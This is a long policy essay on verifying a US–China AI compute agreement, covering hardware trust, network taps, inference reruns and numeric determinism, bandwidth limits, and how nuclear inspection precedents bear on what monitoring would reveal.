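The biggest difficulty is trusting the chipmaker. China would have to believe that Nvidia had not given American agencies a way to forge reports, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), Naci Cankaya of MIRI cites research in which attackers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The layout stayed the same, so the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

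Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This is discouraging for monitoring AI compute, because an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors.

Scale is a second problem. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that Nvidia's version did not yet support work spread across several chips, whereas a large training run uses thousands. Nvidia had said that later products would support larger groups, so this limit may disappear well before the problem of trust is solved.

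A separate secure processor could do the reporting for chips that lack the feature or that one side distrusts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers built-in and retrofitted versions, including one that counts operations across many chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest such a processor could save snapshots of a chip's memory, which the monitor would compare with the declared workload. The secure processor would need to be trustworthy too, but it could be much simpler than the AI chip.

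### Recording what goes in and out

A monitor that doesn't trust the chips can instead record their network traffic with a device called a network tap. Baker and colleagues discuss placing taps on the links between chips, where they would show the computation in the most detail. These links carry enormous amounts of data, and no one has yet shown how to prove from the recordings that a cluster ran only the declared workload.

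Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose recording only the traffic between the data center and the outside world. Their device would hash each piece of data that passes and send the monitor only the hashes, while the operator would keep the data. The monitor could later pick some hashes and demand the data behind them. If the operator had changed even one character, the hash would no longer match. Failing to produce the data would also count as failing the check.

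Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. A fiber splitter, which is little more than two glass strands fused together, would give the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the monitor. The operator could recalculate the hashes and confirm that the device had sent nothing else. To stop the operator from hiding messages, the device would even out the timing of the traffic and replace the parts of each packet that a sender can normally choose.

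This is meant to make a forbidden training run inside the building useless, because the operator could not send the results out without leaving a record. It would not prevent the run itself. Someone could still carry the weights out on a portable drive, so the building would also need checks at the doors, like the portal monitoring described earlier.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The faster links between chips are harder. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya writes that engineers don't yet know whether the light would need amplification after a splitter divides it. Cankaya recommends starting with an inference-only demonstration.

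Progress has been slow compared with the plans that depend on it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and its verification plan relies on taps and reruns. Amodo Design, a hardware company building prototypes for this approach, graded 17 areas of the engineering work. *Fides*, which presents an open-source software version of such a tap, reports that work in most of those areas had not started or was not on track.

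### One day at an inference service

Suppose a company declares that its cluster of 100,000 chips only answers users' questions with one approved model. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An average request has 5,400 tokens of input and 600 of output, as on one large service in late 2025. The monitor checks a day's work like this:

1. During the day, the taps send hashes of all the traffic, and the operator stores the traffic itself.
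2. Afterward, the monitor chooses 3,200 requests at random.
3. The operator copies these requests, the recorded answers and the technical settings to a small cluster in the same building that has no outside connection.
4. The small cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, runs the approved model on the same inputs, and compares the results with the recorded answers.
5. The monitor learns whether the answers matched and, if some didn't, which hashes they belong to.

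Cankaya's system overview recommends at least three separate sets of computers for step 4, one trusted by the operator, one by the monitor and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if all three agree. Each party can use fast chips that it doesn't trust, if a simple device that it does trust gives those chips the input and withholds the recorded output. A sabotaged chip then can't copy the recorded output and can match it only by doing the calculation.

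Nuclear inspectors have used a similar arrangement for warheads. Systems such as CIVET and TRIS analyze a warhead's radiation inside a closed device and show the inspector only whether the warhead passed. But those devices do one fixed calculation on a small amount of data, while the computers here have to run a large AI model.

The arithmetic is the same as for random checks of chips. With 3,200 reruns, the monitor has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, the reruns take about 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, roughly a millionth of what the cluster does in a day. Cankaya (2026) calculates in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that three ordinary server processors could do this much work in a day, or about thirty if they also had to imitate the chips' rounding.

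Sampling therefore needs few enough reruns to be practical for the training rule. A forbidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take up 3.2% of this cluster's work over 90 days. If the operator disguised all of it as answers to users, and each record stood for about the same amount of work, 71 random reruns would give a 90% chance of finding at least one disguised record. But reruns can only test work that the operator recorded. To find computation that left no record, the monitor needs compute accounting, which has larger margins of error.

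### Why honest reruns can differ

Step 4 is hard because two runs of the same model often give slightly different numbers, even when nobody cheats. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

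An AI chip splits long sums into parts and adds them in parallel. The order of addition affects the rounding, and it depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The difference is usually too small to matter. Occasionally, two possible next words have nearly equal scores and the rounding determines which one the model picks, after which the rest of the answer can be completely different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a large model received the same question 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness turned off, and gave 80 different answers.

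Karvonen and colleagues found a way to tolerate these differences. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software typically adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the monitor use the same random numbers, the monitor can calculate which token it would have picked at each point in the recorded answer. Where its pick differs from the recorded token, it also calculates the gap between their totals. Rounding errors alone produce few mismatches, mostly with small gaps, while a different model produces more mismatches or larger gaps.

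In tests of the method, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With only 300 tokens of output, it almost perfectly detected a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each. Compressing a model is a realistic way to cheat, because the compressed model needs less computing and leaves time on the chips for other work. The method is less sensitive when the monitor has to accept answers from several types of chip. For one model running on two types, normal variation made it hard to notice a small change in how randomly the model chose its words.

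Any tolerance for mismatches also leaves room to hide information in the answers, and a busy service produces many answers. Cankaya's paper on exact recomputation therefore tries to eliminate the tolerance. In Cankaya's tests, standard software with no special settings gave results that were identical to the last bit as long as the model weights, type of chip, software, division of work among chips, and batch size stayed the same. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it as a single number. Results still varied for some compressed models, whose software adds partial sums in whatever order they finish.

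The monitor doesn't need the same kind of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In a test on one part of a small model, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real chip.

Rounding can then be evidence of undeclared work, because an operator who secretly processed extra requests alongside the declared ones would often change the batch size, and with it the last digits of the results. This check does not always work, since some batch sizes give identical results. Some developers also use software that makes the results independent of batch size, which simplifies reruns but removes this clue.

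These results cover inference on Nvidia chips, and the imitation program has reproduced only a model with 4 billion weights, tiny by current standards. Larger models also gave identical results when Cankaya ran them twice on the same hardware. Training is harder to reproduce because its software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Developers can avoid this, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done for its V4 model.

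One reader of Cankaya's system overview objected that exact reruns would force operators to freeze all their software, since any update could change the results. The reader also argued that serious work would move to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that reproducible results are already normal for inference. The reader accepted this but maintained that training is harder, and Cankaya agrees that verifying training may have to wait. For now, Cankaya would verify inference and audit models after training.

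Zero-knowledge proofs, which let the operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, may eventually replace the small cluster. Existing methods are very slow. One takes 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues consider such proofs impractical because proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take weeks. Cankaya is more hopeful because one pass can cover a finished answer and the monitor needs only a sample. In that case, 100 chips out of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day, enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of all answers were false. However, these proofs use whole numbers, so they would not exactly reproduce the chips' rounding.

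### Keeping groups of chips apart

The limits described earlier on connections between chips would make forbidden training difficult, so the monitor would not have to recognize it. How much the limits slow training depends on how much bandwidth they allow.

The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts current links between server racks at about 400 gigabytes a second. It estimates from Google's published volume of text that a rack used for inference needs about 20 kilobytes a second, and suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes a second. Sharing the corrections from one training step of a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take 2.5 seconds over current links and 116 days at that limit.

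The essay considers this practical with a year's preparation, because engineers would only have to unplug cables and install simple devices. It would hamper text services only slightly, but video services much more, because video needs far more bandwidth. It would also hamper very large models that need several racks to produce a single answer.

A limit of this kind shows what the chips could not have done with known methods, so it becomes weaker as those methods improve. Even with the hundredfold compression developers can already achieve, sharing the corrections would take more than a day. But nobody knows how much researchers could reduce that time if a treaty gave them a strong reason to try.

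### When training looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes all of these checks harder, because the model spends much of the training writing answers, which is nearly the same work as serving a user. This stage is inference, and a power meter or a count of operations would record it as such.

Communication limits do little to slow this kind of training, since text takes up little bandwidth. Developers could also generate the answers in one place and update the weights in another. The essay warns that a state with a small hidden cluster could update the weights there and generate most of the answers in its declared data centers. It would have to send each new version of the model to those data centers and get the answers back, so it could not avoid the taps entirely. But according to the essay, the prototypes available when it was written probably would not have slowed such training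 much.

Reruns are a better defense, because a model in training keeps changing and its answers should not match those of the approved model. The essay estimates that any one of three measures would probably delay training with current methods by at least a year:

- compute accounting that explains more than 95% of the computation;
- complete erasure of the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a new version of the model cannot build up there;
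- reruns exact enough that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data, compared with about 1% in the prototypes it considered.

Erasure is a long way from this goal. To show that memory holds nothing else, the operator fills it with random data and then quickly answers questions about what is stored where. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this takes about 24 hours for a current Nvidia server, mostly because its disks are slow, or 43 minutes without the disks. The required accounting is also difficult because chip speeds vary so much. Exact reruns look closest to ready, at least for small text models.

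The essay first called it an open question whether such measures could be ready at short notice. A later addition describes them as feasible and predicts prototypes of some within months. The essay still warns that AI systems able to invent new training methods quickly could find ways around all of them.

Even a perfect rerun can't show whether an approved model's answers went to a user or became training material for another model, because the computation is the same in both cases. IAEA inspectors can follow a fuel assembly to its next location, but a monitor can't follow every copy of a text. Cankaya suggests having AI systems read the sampled requests and look for forbidden purposes. This could catch some misuse, but several readers of the draft expected so many false alarms that people would start to ignore the real ones.

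### How well would this hold up against a state?

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described a plausible solution to every technical problem they found. They conclude that states could become confident in verification once the research is done. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also describes "workable approaches" and argues that investing now would create more political options later. Scher and Thiergart think verification is likely feasible even if governments need it very soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

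The doubts are mainly about the opponent. A government can study the equipment for years, rehearse an attack on a copy of it, and order its companies to help. Cankaya accepts all of this but thinks the monitor has an advantage, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to succeed every time, while the monitor needs to catch it only once. Cheating doesn't pay if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

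This is a good argument when the gain is modest. But if a state believes that one successful run would give it a permanent lead, the gain it expects may be larger than any penalty other countries could impose.

The argument also requires a failed check to be evidence of falsification. If one honest record in 10,000 fails because of a software fault, 3,200 reruns a day will produce a failure about every three days. An operator who falsified one record in 10,000 would cause failures at the same rate. The monitor would have to investigate each failure closely enough to tell a fault from falsification, and the parties would need to agree in advance on how. Cankaya leaves that procedure to later work, and one reader considered it the least developed part of the proposal.

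The optimists have the better case on inference, where the remaining work is mostly engineering and testing, but the doubters have the better case on training, because exact reruns are unproven at that scale and the line between training and inference is getting less clear. An agreement needed in the next year or two would therefore probably have to use simpler rules. It could require most monitored data centers to run only approved models, so that any answer the monitor could not reproduce would need an explanation. It could also limit permitted training to a few sites, where human inspectors could make up for what the instruments miss.

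## How much would monitoring reveal besides compliance?

Human inspectors could make up for many gaps in the instruments, but the host has to accept whatever else they learn. Nuclear monitoring has mostly revealed little beyond compliance, since an inspector can weigh the plutonium in a can without learning how to design a bomb. Counting AI chips also reveals fairly little, but checking a training run reveals much more, because the best evidence of what the run did is the weights, data and methods that the developer most wants to protect, and anyone who sees them may be able to copy them.

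### How hosts limit what nuclear inspectors learn

A comprehensive safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to request only the information it needs and to protect the industrial secrets it learns. If a state considers a drawing especially sensitive, inspectors must read it on the state's premises and cannot take a copy away. The state can also ask for a boundary around a secret step in its process, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without looking inside. State officials may escort the inspectors, and the state can reject any individual the agency proposes. According to Mayhew and colleagues, secrecy in IAEA safeguards mostly protects intellectual property, such as the design of a plant, rather than national security.

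Inspections under the Additional Protocol can extend to places that hold no declared nuclear material. The host can ask for managed access at these places, which lets it limit what inspectors see as long as they can still establish that nothing undeclared is going on. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists similar measures, such as clearing papers from desks, covering equipment and logging off computers. The host may also restrict a chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present, or have inspectors pick a few buildings at random instead of opening all of them.

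Agreeing on such limits can take years. Centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and would help other countries make bomb material, so from 1980 to 1983 the countries developing the technology negotiated over how inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls. They settled on a limited number of unannounced visits a year. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels and refused to let inspectors see them. A compromise that autumn let inspectors see more of the pipes and valves but kept the centrifuges covered.

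Warheads are even more sensitive. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, inspectors could choose a missile at a base, have the host open the missile's front end, and count the covered warheads. If the host said that another object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. But covers can hide too much. In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russian covers had sometimes kept inspectors from confirming the number of warheads during inspections under the earlier START treaty.

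### Turning a secret measurement into a yes or no

Counting covered objects does not prove that they are warheads. To check, inspectors need a detector that measures each secret object and an information barrier, a device or program that shows them only whether the object passed.

In the attribute method, an object passes if its measurements fall within agreed ranges. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a system for plutonium between 1996 and 2002, under the Trilateral Initiative. Suppose the agreed minimum is 2 kg and a container holds 4 kg. Inspectors see a green light and learn only that the container holds at least 2 kg. Mayhew and colleagues point out that a narrow range reveals more about the object, while a wide one makes it easier for other radioactive material to pass.

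Repeated measurements could also reveal an item's mass. If inspectors could change the minimum each time, every measurement could halve the range of possible masses. Ten measurements would determine the mass of any item up to 8 kg to within about 8 g (8,000 ÷ 2<sup>10</sup>). The parties therefore have to fix the minimum in advance and limit the number of measurements.

The template method compares the object with a genuine warhead, and some versions never record the secret. In a zero-knowledge design that Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published in 2014, neutrons pass through the object onto a grid of detectors. Beforehand, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count. Where 400 neutrons should get through a genuine warhead, the host sets 600, and where 700 should get through, it sets 300. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, which reveals nothing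 about its shape, while a fake leaves some detectors too high or too low. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the genuine warhead and which on the object. A host that had adjusted one set to suit a fake would risk having it used on the genuine warhead.

Interest in these methods extends beyond the West. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) cites a recent zero-knowledge protocol from the China Institute of Atomic Energy. But no treaty has yet used any system for confirming that an object is a warhead. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the end of the Trilateral Initiative to lost political momentum and unresolved questions about how to authenticate the equipment.

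### Has the IAEA kept its secrets?

As far as outsiders can tell, the IAEA has a good record of protecting industrial secrets. There is no well-known case of an inspector passing one company's plant design to another, and the agency publishes only a summary of its annual safeguards findings. Its record on information with military value is more disputed.

Most of the disputes involve Iran. In 2010 Iran barred two IAEA inspectors, whom it accused of reporting falsely and disclosing information too early. In 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for Iran. In June 2025 Iranian state media claimed to have documents showing that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. Nobody has been able to confirm this independently. A few weeks earlier, the IAEA had said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had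 collected and analyzed highly confidential IAEA documents. An inspectorate for AI would be an even more attractive target for spies, since its files could contain the secrets of several competing laboratories.

The worst abuse involved a different body, UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In the 1990s American intelligence used it to help eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. Newspapers revealed this in January 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft bombed the country. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and the UN replaced it within a year.

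Confidentiality rules are harder to trust when the inspectors work for a rival government. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China each run its own verification effort, based on its intelligence agencies, alongside a common technical body.

### Why a training run is harder to check discreetly

The amount of collateral information depends on the question inspectors ask.

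| Question | Evidence | What else the evidence could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How much plutonium is in this can? | Neutron and gamma-ray counts | Little, unless the plutonium is a weapon part |
| How many warheads are on this missile? | A count of covered objects | How heavily the state arms that missile |
| How many AI chips are in this building? | A physical count and serial numbers | Computing capacity, and any smuggled chips |
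| Are the chips training a model? | Power readings | When the developer starts and stops large runs |
| Did the approved model write this answer? | A rerun in a closed room | Little, if only the verdict leaves the room |
| Did this training run follow its declaration? | Saved weights, training data and settings | The model, and how to make a better one |

*ReplayAudit* (2026) tests a way to check a company that adapts a model for a customer. The auditor repeats selected intervals of the training and compares the results with sealed records. To repeat an interval, the auditor needs the weights at its start, the internal state of the training program and the exact batches of data, all of which the current method discloses. This disclosure did no harm in the tests, which used public data and public models with at most 14 billion weights. Hiding this material from the auditor remains a goal.

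A stolen model is also much easier to use than a stolen centrifuge design. Abdul Qadeer Khan left the Netherlands with centrifuge designs in 1975, and Pakistan then needed years of work and a worldwide purchasing network to produce bomb material. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only suitable chips to run it, and could do so the same day.

One solution is to run the check somewhere the secrets cannot leave. Ansari notes that Yonadav Shavit thought zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for large training runs and instead proposed a neutral cluster that both sides trust. The closed room for rerunning answers works on the same principle. If it reports one pass or fail for each of 3,200 checks a day, it releases only 400 bytes a day. At that rate, even a sabotaged chip that could choose every verdict would need about 2.5 billion days to send out a trillion one-byte weights.

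However, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into less than a tenth of one day's verdicts, so a narrow channel protects a model far better than it protects a short secret. To send the key, the chip would have to make more than a hundred checks fail that should have passed. Both sides would notice, but the key might already have leaked by then.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the room. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a model with fixed weights reaches a stated score on public text. The auditor learns that the claim is true but nothing more about the weights. Such a proof could confirm that a declared model is below a capability limit. It gives no evidence about whether the developer also trained another model, so a monitor would still need compute accounting.

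Less technical methods face the same difficulty. Scher and Thiergart consider having inspectors sit beside researchers who are testing what a model can do. The inspectors need close access to the model to be sure it is the right one, and this access is itself a security risk.

### Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman regard this conflict as the main obstacle to arms control in general. As Daley summarizes their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if the monitored state can safely allow as much access as the other side requires. The conflict is most severe when outside observation is not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work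 go on together.

After 1991, Saddam Hussein's government had to convince inspectors that Iraq had no banned weapons left, but the inspections also exposed the security services that kept it in power. The eavesdropping carried out through UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, shows that the government had reason to fear this exposure. Baker notes that the Soviet Union rejected inspections for the 1972 missile agreements because of concerns about espionage. The United States and the Soviet Union had to rely on satellites and their own intelligence instead, so the agreements could cover only what was visible from a distance.

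An AI agreement would raise both dangers in this argument, attack and loss. Daley lists what a monitor could learn while checking that a run stayed below its limit, including how quickly the state can mobilize compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. An enemy could use this to choose targets. The added danger is modest for the largest data centers, because satellites already show where they are. Loss is the more serious danger, because someone with access to a laboratory's systems might be able to take the model itself, whereas an American inspector could not take a missile from a Soviet base.

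The limits Coe and Vaynman describe can change, though. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections in 1972, but they accepted them in 1987 for a whole class of missiles and in 1991 for long-range ones. By then both governments wanted an agreement more, even though inspectors posed no less of a spying risk.

### How easily is military use distinguished, and how deeply is it embedded?

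Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. If outsiders can't easily distinguish military from civilian use, inspectors need closer access. If the technology is also deeply integrated into civilian industry, that access reveals more secrets that have nothing to do with weapons.

Daley reports that they contrast silo-based missiles with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and plainly military, whereas a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building full of unrelated commercial secrets. The table applies the same two scales to nuclear material and compute, with "military" extended to any use an agreement forbids.

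| Technology | Telling forbidden from permitted use | Integration into civilian industry |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Easy, even from a satellite | Very low |
| Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Fairly easy with measurements on site | Low, limited to a few plants |
| Enrichment plants | Possible with regular access | Moderate, limited to nuclear power |
| Large clusters of AI chips | Fairly easy if the rule is about size | High |
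| Workloads on those chips | Hard, even with access | Very high |
| Biotechnology | Hard, even with access | Very high |

Compute therefore belongs in two places in the table. A rule about the size of clusters is comparable to a rule about enrichment plants, except that far more industries depend on the equipment. A rule about training runs is closer to biotechnology, where inspection has been hard to establish. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no standing inspectorate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a protocol that would have created an inspectorate, because they feared for their trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley adds that disputes over biodefense and export controls also contributed to the rejection.

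### Daley's feedback loop

Daley thinks secrecy, better analysis and political doubt reinforce one another:

1. A state fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, the other side is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

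Better AI makes both the fear and the doubt worse. Analysts who can find a forbidden run in a set of records can also use those records to learn how often a laboratory starts new experiments, or how reliable its chips are. They can combine the records with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers. They can also store them, so the monitored state has to consider what its rival might infer with the tools available in five years. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

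Daley's argument about doubt draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. A 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome reduced the seismic signal about 70-fold, enough to make a 1-kiloton test look like a 14-ton explosion. But a cheat would have to dig a huge cavity unnoticed and keep radioactive gas from escaping. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed conditions that favored the cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters emphasized how hard evasion would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Both sides had real technical arguments. Opponents of an AI agreement would have much more material for arguing that states could cheat, because there are many ways to hide a training run.

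The loop is plausible, but only if the state hands over data that reveal more than whether it complied. Better analysis can extract a lot from a year of power readings, but almost nothing from a "yes" that would have been the same for every compliant run. Arms control has also had long periods in which access grew instead of shrinking. The loop is therefore a good reason to prefer verdicts to raw data and to delete records early, but it does little to show that agreement is impossible.

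Daley's remedy is filterability, which means that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The IAEA's jointly used cameras partly meet this standard, because the inspected state receives the same pictures as the agency. Daley says it is still conjecture whether monitoring of advanced AI could meet it against a hostile state. Filterability also cannot limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

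Another way to weaken the loop is to take the decision about extra access away from politicians. Uppsala University (2026) proposes that an anomaly in the compute data automatically trigger a right to inspect, because states have historically not demanded such inspections when a great power backed the suspect. Access would then stay narrow until there was a specific reason to widen it. But the trigger would have to be very reliable. At 0.1% false alarms per site per day, the rate for the simulated power meter, 500 data centers would produce an unjustified inspection every other day, and each would give inspectors another look inside.

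### Can anyone measure the leak?

Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced the information leaked in six verification tasks. This is useful because the parties could argue about a measured amount of leakage instead of a general fear of it. But the tasks were limited in scope, and Daley does not treat the results as evidence that a whole monitoring system could protect sensitive information from a state that asks many questions and combines the answers.

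Monitoring tasks that each leave a secret fairly safe can reveal it when combined. Suppose a rival wants to know the size of a secret model and considers 16 sizes equally likely. If a compliance report rules out all but four, the rival's chance of guessing correctly rises from one in 16 to one in four. A second report on something else might rule out three of those four, leaving only the correct size. A test of leakage therefore has to cover everything the monitor receives over the life of the agreement, plus whatever the rival already knows.

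No test can guarantee the last part, since nobody knows exactly what the rival knows. The parties could still limit the total information the reports reveal. Once the reports reached that limit, the monitor would have to ask less often or accept vaguer answers.

### Letting inspectors see everything

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that monitoring need not wait for privacy-preserving technology. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question employees and have AI systems search the records for possible violations.

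Much of the equipment already exists, because companies log their experiments and many record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors with access to these records could check rules that can't be checked with a power meter. They could look at whether the largest jobs were meant to make AI more capable, or which abilities a set of training data was meant to improve. They could also tell whether a model's answers were going to users or being used to train another model, which rerunning the computation cannot show.

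The proposal argues that monitoring would sacrifice little secrecy because AI secrets already leak. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide chat. States can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks and tamper with hardware before delivery. On this view, a country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival even without monitoring.

This is the weakest part of the case, because the commentary gives good reasons to think theft is possible but doesn't estimate how much leaks or how quickly. A secret that takes a year to leak still gives its owner a year's lead, and inspectors could reduce that to days. Ho and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a year of better methods has about the same effect as six times as much compute. Full disclosure to a rival who is a year behind could therefore make each of its chips about six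 times as useful, including any it has hidden. The inspections would then weaken the chip limits that are supposed to back them up.

The nuclear precedent also supports the proposal less than it seems to. AI Frontiers points out that Russian and American inspectors entered each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. But those warheads were under covers, and the inspectors could not read the files of the laboratories that designed them. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors, who typically examined particular items in depth. Access to whole areas went mainly to international bodies. Whole-lab inspection would give a rival's inspectors the kind of access that states have usually reserved for neutral ones.

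Inspectors have usually gotten nearly unlimited access only when a state had given up its program or lost a war. South Africa let the IAEA go anywhere at any time after it had dismantled its bombs and had little left to protect. If the United States and China both stopped advanced AI research, they might accept whole-lab inspection for the same reason, since methods lose much of their value when nobody is allowed to use them. Whole-lab inspection is much less suited to an agreement to slow down, because the companies would still be competing.

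In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) also argues for using software rather than human inspectors because engineers can build software that erases what it has examined, whereas people remember what they see. Harack cites a demonstration of such tools by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The argument is right about leaks, but such software can check only for what its designers thought of in advance. An inspector who notices that a whole team has moved to an unknown building may catch a violation that no program was designed to detect.

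A compromise would be to allow a few inspectors under strict managed access. They could interview staff and choose logs at random, but they would have to read the logs on the company's premises, under escort, and could take away only findings that both sides had reviewed. This would slow the leak of detailed methods but not stop it, because a skilled engineer can remember an important idea and explain it later in a sentence.

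### What would Beijing and Washington object to?

Chatham House writes that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If so, China would reject whole-lab inspection and any rerun of training in which a foreign auditor handles the data. It might still accept checks run in a closed room if only the verdicts are released. For Chinese companies that publish their models, revealing weights is also less of a concern than revealing methods and data.

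China may be more sensitive about hardware than the nuclear comparison suggests. A full inventory would include smuggled chips, and their serial numbers could help American prosecutors trace the sellers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a certain date, or a rule that inspectors may not share serial numbers with law enforcement. Without either protection, China would have a reason to hide those chips even if it did not intend to break the limits on training.

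Chatham House sees no incentive for the United States to constrain its AI industry through an international agreement, since the government can regulate it at home if it wants to. It also expects companies to resist costly transparency. The leading American laboratories could lose more by disclosing their methods than a competitor that is behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed work on tools for pacing AI development, but that does not commit them to opening their code to Chinese inspectors.

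*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power. If that is right, a country that discloses how to build it loses much more than a company's profits.

The United States would probably demand limits on inspections like those it attached to earlier treaties. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it insisted that no sample collected in the United States be sent abroad for analysis. The law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the American version of the Additional Protocol contains a similar exclusion. China would surely want the same rights. Either country could then bar inspectors at any time from a data center that serves both the public and an intelligence agency, unless the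 parties had first moved government work to separate buildings and agreed on how many chips those buildings may hold.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop an agreement before technical limits do. Uppsala University recommends that each government begin by overseeing its own laboratories. American inspectors could then learn an American company's secrets without passing them to China, and both countries could find out which checks work and how much they reveal. But China would have little reason to believe the American findings until its own inspectors, or a device both countries trust, could confirm them.
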